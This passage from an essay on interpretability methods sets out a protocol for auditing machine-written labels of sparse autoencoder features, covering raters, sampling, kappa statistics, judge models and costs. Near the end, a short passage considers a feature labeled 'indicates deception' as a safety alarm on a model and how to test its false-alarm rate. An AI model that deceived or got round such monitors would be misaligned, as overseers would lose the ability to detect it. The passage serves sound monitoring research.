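| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The effects of the two single features could be due to chance. "Names the model doesn't know" may still fairly describe when the first feature is active, but there is little evidence that this feature makes the model decline. The Llama direction is nearly enough to produce the behavior, yet removing it hardly changes the behavior, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

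The grammar features did well on nouns that the annotators hadn't used. These features come from the same annotation project as the labels in McCann's study, so labels too broad to tell features apart can still identify a group that the model uses. The test supports the group as a whole but doesn't confirm each label.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence against a label than a successful one is for it. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), switching off a single feature rarely changed the behavior the researchers already knew it was tied to, and they warn that a concept can be spread over several features. Mistakes in the test can also hide an effect. The first steering test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* pushed one feature in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero. A positive control helps rule out such mistakes. Che and Li used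 a direction already known to make models refuse instructions. Setting it to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so their method could detect an effect of that size.

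## A protocol for labeling features

Suppose a team has trained an SAE and kept the 100,000 features that are active on at least 36 texts in its sample. If two people each spent ten minutes on every feature, they would need about 33,000 hours in total, or 17 person-years. A language model therefore has to write and score the labels, and people can only audit a sample. The audit described here combines steps that researchers have tried on features with steps from sleep laboratories. Its reporting follows the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), a 15-item checklist that eight experts published for medical research in 2011.

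### Writing the manual

The team first writes a manual, because raters with different unwritten rules will disagree however careful they are.

| Topic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | Label what the marked tokens have in common. Use the surrounding text only where it changes their meaning or grammar. |
| Evidence | Read 24 active excerpts, eight from each third of the feature's activation range, and 12 inactive ones. |
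| Form | Describe one property in at most 20 words, including exceptions. Give two labels only if no single property covers both groups of texts. Record effects on output in a separate field. |
| Weak activations | Give the share of excerpts that fit the label in each third of the range. |
| No label | Write "no adequate label" if you have read everything and found no pattern. Write "not enough evidence" if the excerpts are too similar to decide. |

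The rule about units guards against the common error of naming a text's topic and missing its grammar. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) already gives a judge model similar instructions. The judge must treat the most strongly activated words as the primary evidence and give no credit to a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence. It may accept a list of terms only if they share one property, and it must treat vague words such as "things" or "terms" with caution.

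Short labels often fit many features, so raters need room to state exceptions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* analyzed a collection in which human labels averaged three words. Twenty words are enough for a label such as "words for lateness, but not 'late' as a time of day". Excerpts come from the whole activation range because those that activate a feature strongly often look different from those that activate it weakly. The "no adequate label" option keeps raters from inventing a pattern.

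### Training the raters

Two raters practice by separately labeling 30 features that won't appear in the audit. They then discuss their disagreements for two hours and correct the manual. They can also check each label against the feature's recorded activity on new texts to find out where the label fails. Sleep scorers lack this kind of feedback because they can only compare their answers with other people's.

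Raters reach agreement on the practice features by discussing them, so that agreement isn't evidence of reliability. In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026), two coders discussed 20 AI-written comments on students' work until they agreed on everything. They then independently coded a random fifth of the full set, and κ was between 0.66 and 0.88 on the criteria for which the researchers could calculate it.

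A discussion can also leave the manual unclear to anyone who wasn't there. The two raters in *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (2026) disagreed about whether students were reasoning about an object or only mentioning it. Feature raters could easily have the same dispute over a text that mentions lateness in passing. The two raters revised their codebook together without fully resolving the problem, and the researchers note that a third rater from outside the discussions would be stronger evidence. In this protocol, the team therefore recruits a third rater, who learns only from the finished manual and written feedback on the practice features.

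### Drawing the audit sample

The audit sample has to include features that are hard to label. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used labels to predict whether features of a medical search model would be active on given passages. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary.

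A simple random sample would contain few rare features, which tend to be less stable. Suppose 80,000 of the team's features are common and 20,000 are rare. The team draws 100 at random from each group, then weights the results by each group's share of the dictionary. If the raters accept 70 of the common features' labels and 40 of the rare ones', they have accepted 55% of the sample, but the estimate for the dictionary is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) used the same approach in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. They included extra cases of two diagnoses on which pathologists often disagree, and planned to adjust for how common each diagnosis is.

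The team also reports how many features it excluded before sampling. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten active examples per feature, they lost 51% of their Apertus-8B features.

### How many features to rate

The main yes-or-no question is whether a rater accepts the machine's label for a feature. To estimate κ to within $\pm w$ with 95% confidence, the team needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p_o(1-p_o)}{w^2(1-p_e)^2}$$

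features. Suppose the raters agree on 85% of features and would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is 0.70. With 200 features, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/(200 \times 0.5^2)}$ = 0.050 and the margin is ±0.10. With 50 features, the margin is ±0.20. Each group of 100 features gives a margin of ±0.14, so the audit can detect only large differences in agreement between common and rare features.

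In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) describe two obstetricians who agreed on 17 of 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Their κ was also about 0.70, but with so few recordings the 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 1.00. In *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) calculate that estimating κ to within ±0.05 takes 784 items, and that a study needs 503 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a κ of 0.70 from a minimum of 0.60. The team's 200 features are therefore enough for a useful estimate of κ, but too few to show reliably that it exceeds 0.60.

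These calculations assume that raters accept about half of the labels. If they accepted 80% and still agreed on 85% of features, chance agreement would be 68% and κ would be 0.53. The margin with 200 features would then be ±0.15, and reducing it to ±0.10 would take about 480 features.

Having each rater judge many texts per feature doesn't solve the problem, because texts for the same feature are related. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, describe a student who asked for statistical help after the data had been collected. Two raters had each evaluated 2,625 spots, but the spots came from only five blood vessels in three patients. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, nobody reported the agreement analysis. They advise researchers to plan the analysis before collecting data, and to decide then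 whether the raters represent only themselves or a wider group.

That last question matters here because the margin for κ covers only the choice of features, not the choice of raters. Two raters from one laboratory may agree better than two strangers would. Adding raters helps with this but requires more ratings in total. In one of Vanbelle and colleagues' examples, a study reaches the same precision with three raters and 144 items (432 ratings) as with eight raters and 95 items (760 ratings). Features are plentiful, so the team uses few raters and more features, and limits its conclusions to people with similar training.

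### Rating and adjudicating

For each feature, the two main raters first write their own labels without seeing the machine's, which would influence them. They then receive the machine's label without its score and apply it to 24 new texts. The feature is active on half of these texts, but the raters don't know which ones. Finally, they see the feature's activity and accept or reject the label. Neither rater sees the other's answers, a rule the AASM also applies to sleep scorers in their quarterly tests.

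The third rater applies the machine's label to the same texts for 100 of the features. For 50 features, this rater also applies each main rater's label, on separate days, to test whether the two labels mean the same thing. After a month, the main raters repeat their work on 20 features, which helps separate slips from lasting differences of opinion.

The team also compares how often each rater accepts a label. In Vanbelle and colleagues' example, five obstetricians had an average pairwise agreement of 73% and a κ of 0.45. One called 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others called 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, agreement was 88% and κ was 0.75. With only two raters, nobody could have known which one was unusual.

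If the main raters disagree about accepting a label, the third rater votes independently. All three then discuss the feature for at most two rounds, citing rules from the manual. If they still disagree, they reject the label and mark it as unresolved. This default comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), whose coders give a paper the lower score unless it contains explicit evidence for the higher one. A fixed default stops the most persistent rater from deciding the result, though it makes the share of accepted labels slightly too low.

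The team keeps every original vote and the reason for it, because later researchers may want a different rule. It also asks raters whether the case is borderline and how confident they are, two questions copied from Oster and colleagues' form for pathologists.

### Testing the judge model and its scores

The three raters' answers on 100 features are enough for the alternative annotator test. The team averages the results for each feature before running the test, because the 24 texts aren't independent. It also tests yes and no answers separately, so that a model that always answers no can't pass. Calderon and colleagues found that including four solved examples in the prompt helped nearly every judge model, but asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. Their models date from 2024, so the team tries both prompts on the practice features. If the raters disagree a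 lot, the model will probably fail the test, so a failure doesn't always mean the model is a poor judge.

The team next scores the labels again with new random draws of texts, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the draw can completely change the ranking. The team uses their Stability Check and also reports the typical change in a feature's score. Monti and colleagues calculate that estimating an ICC of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes 401 items measured twice. This step needs no human raters, so the team can easily use 1,000 features.

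On the same texts, the team runs the judge model with shuffled labels and rules that don't use the label. Marks in the excerpts can give away the answer, even in recent data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that the current version of Delphi marks the same position in every inactive excerpt but in only 4% of active ones. A rule that classifies an excerpt as active when that position is unmarked has a balanced accuracy of 0.978. The team can prevent this by giving active and inactive excerpts the same pattern of marks.

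### Repeating the audit

Old results may not apply to a new model, so the team tests again whenever it changes the explainer, the judge model or a prompt. It can test a new judge model against the stored votes, which takes no human time. The team keeps those votes private until then because a future model might otherwise learn them in training. A new explainer writes new labels, so people have to rate a fresh sample, perhaps of 50 features. A new SAE has different features, so it needs the full audit.

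For comparison, a year of the AASM's quarterly tests amounts to two and a half nights of sleep, which take 2.5 to 7.5 hours to score.

### Hours and cost

The estimate below assumes five minutes to read the evidence and write a label, ten seconds for each of the 24 new texts, and one minute for the decision, for a total of ten minutes per feature. It also assumes that 30 of the 200 features (15%) are disputed and go to adjudication.

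| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 people × 30 features × 10 min, plus 2 people × 2 h of discussion | 19 |
| Main audit | 2 people × 200 features × 10 min | 67 |
| Third rater, machine's labels | 100 features × 4 min | 7 |
| Third rater, main raters' labels | 50 features × 2 labels × 4 min | 7 |
| Repeat ratings | 2 people × 20 features × 10 min | 7 |
| Adjudication | 3 people × 30 features × 10 min | 15 |

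The total is about 120 hours, or $6,000 at $50 an hour. If every feature took twice as long, the total would be nearly 240 hours. Each main rater works for almost 49 hours, which should be spread over several weeks. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest a limit of 120 recordings for an obstetrician who needs five minutes for each, or ten hours of work in all.

### Steps that researchers have tried on features

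| Step | Evidence from features |
|---|---|
| Manual | Partial: *SAEVerbalizer* gives written rules to a judge model, not to people |
| Training with feedback | None; carried over from sleep scoring |
| Sample across score levels | Tried by Liu and colleagues on 40 features |
| Independent, blind raters | Tried in the same study with two raters |
| Adjudication | Discussion tried with three psychologists; default rule carried over from other coding work |
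| Judge model against raters | Partial: *C²R* compared a model with three people, but not the people with one another |
| New draws | Tested by van der Ben and colleagues |
| Rules that ignore the label | Tested in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* |
| Repeated audit | None; carried over from sleep scoring |

Nobody appears to have run the whole protocol. The steps taken from sleep scoring are the least certain, because there is little evidence that they help even in sleep scoring. The team could test the manual by recruiting a larger group of raters and giving half of them the manual and the other half only a one-line instruction.

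### Choosing statistics and reporting them

GRRAS uses "reliability" more narrowly than most papers on features do, to mean how well ratings distinguish items from one another. It uses "agreement" to mean how nearly identical the ratings are. The team therefore picks a statistic for each in advance.

| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Do two raters accept the same labels? | Cohen's κ, with percent, positive and negative agreement |
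| Do three or more raters agree? | Fleiss' κ, or Krippendorff's alpha if ratings are missing |
| Do raters agree on an ordered scale? | Weighted κ, with penalties fixed in advance |
| Do two written labels mean the same thing? | κ between one person's answers for each label on the same texts |
| How many labels in the dictionary are adequate? | Accepted share, weighted by group |
| Does a label predict activity? | Detection AUC, beside a label-free rule and shuffled labels |
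| Do scores repeat on new texts? | ICC and typical change in score |
| Do the same features rank highest? | Top-$k$ lift |
| Can the judge model replace a rater? | Alternative annotator test |
| Does the model use the feature? | Change in behavior when the feature takes natural values |

Many statistics packages calculate the standard error of κ as if the true κ were zero. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. The error is severe for rare features. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, 1% of which fit the label, the standard error was 0.145, but assuming a true κ of zero gives 0.03. Ordered scales rarely have a simple formula for sample size, and *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* uses simulated data instead.

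The reporting template below adapts the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021). It adds the reference standard, which Oster and colleagues recommend including, and details of the models and scores. Its results are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Title | "Agreement between raters on machine-written feature labels" |
| Purpose | Estimate how many labels are adequate for browsing; previous agreement figures |
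| Features | 100,000 active on at least 36 texts; 31,000 excluded |
| Texts and models | Corpus, size and number of draws; version and prompt of the explainer and judge model |
| Raters | Two trained together, one from the manual alone; experience of each |
| Sample | 100 common and 100 rare features, chosen to estimate κ to ±0.10 |
| Procedure | Manual version 1.2; independent ratings; own label written first; 20 features repeated after a month |
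| Reference standard | Two matching votes, or adjudication with rejection as the default; 6 features unresolved |
| Agreement | 85%; κ 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80); positive 0.86, negative 0.83; acceptance rate of each rater |
| Label scores | Detection AUC, label-free rule, shuffled labels, ICC and typical change |
| Practical meaning | Good enough for browsing, but not for relying on one label |
| Data | All votes, reasons, texts and code |

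### Different demands for different uses

Someone browsing a dictionary can read the active excerpts next to a label, so a wrong label wastes only a few minutes. An audit of 50 features is enough to warn users how often labels fail. It would take two raters about 30 hours, including training but not adjudication. A margin of ±0.20 is crude, but exploratory work has accepted similar margins. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* describes about ±0.18 as adequate for a first test on 59 patients.

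Researchers comparing SAEs mainly need trustworthy averages. They should use the same texts, explainer and judge model for every SAE, repeat the comparison over several draws, and hide from raters which SAE a feature came from. They should also use more than one score, because a difference on one may nearly disappear on another. On Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

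A safety claim usually depends on one feature, so the average quality of a dictionary hardly matters. Suppose a company wants to use a feature labeled "indicates deception" as an alarm. Testers who find no false alarms in 300 honest texts can conclude only that the false alarm rate is probably below 1%. If one text in 1,000 is deceptive, a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every deceptive text. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest texts with no false alarms. Testers should also try near misses, such as fiction about liars, and check whether the feature reappears in other SAEs.

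If the company also claims that the model uses the feature to deceive, it needs an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends an edit that changes only the feature's contribution to the activations $x$:

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Here $f_i'$ is the feature's new value. Replacing $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction would also delete everything the SAE failed to capture, and that loss might change the output by itself. Even an edit that avoids this loss can mislead, like one described in the survey that changed the model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit. A successful intervention therefore shows that the feature can affect the behavior, but the company still has to show that it normally does.

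### Objections to standard labeling

One objection to the protocol is its cost. A full audit costs about six cents per feature in the dictionary, which is a small expense for a project of this size but a large one for a student with a small SAE. The student can instead run the automatic checks and rate 50 features with a colleague. The protocol becomes expensive when many individual labels matter, because auditing 200 features doesn't show which of the other 99,800 labels are correct. Researchers should then rate only the labels they intend to rely on.

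A more serious objection is that the field is too young for a standard. Researchers still disagree about whether single features are the right unit, and a popular manual could discourage them from looking for better units. Sleep medicine kept its first manual for almost forty years and still has N1, a stage on which scorers agree poorly. Checklists can also be unreliable. In *The reliability of a quality appraisal tool for studies of diagnostic reliability*, reviewers used a checklist to assess 30 studies, and κ for its items ranged from 0.27, for whether the study's subjects were representative, to 0.92.

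This is a good argument against a single compulsory manual, but a weaker one against common reporting standards. A laboratory can label regions of activation space instead of features and still report its raters, texts and votes. GRRAS leaves study design to the researchers, and it is being revised. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, plan to review 11 years of methods research for the new version. Their review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so interpretability researchers will probably have to write their own rules for explainers and judge models. Manuals should have version numbers, and teams should expect to replace them.

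Others propose dropping labels and testing features directly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features of vision models with concepts that people have already marked in images. It then checks the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. This method needs neither the explainer nor a new study with human raters. But it can find only concepts on the annotators' list, and it depends on how reliably the annotators marked those concepts.

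If researchers already know what they are looking for, they may not need an SAE. The survey recommends starting with a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations with labeled examples. To control the output, it recommends trying directions computed directly from the activations. In one benchmark on controlling a model's output language, these directions scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3, although the two methods were applied at different layers. A company that wants to detect deception should therefore compare its feature with a probe before paying to audit the label.

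Labels are most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. A probe for deception can't reveal that a model represents something else nobody thought to test, but a person searching 100,000 labels might notice it. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that interventions don't yet scale to millions of features, and consider the two approaches complementary. Researchers can sensibly use labels to find candidates and direct tests to confirm them. The audit then estimates how many of the labels searched are wrong, but it can't count the features that searchers miss because their labels are plausible but misleading.
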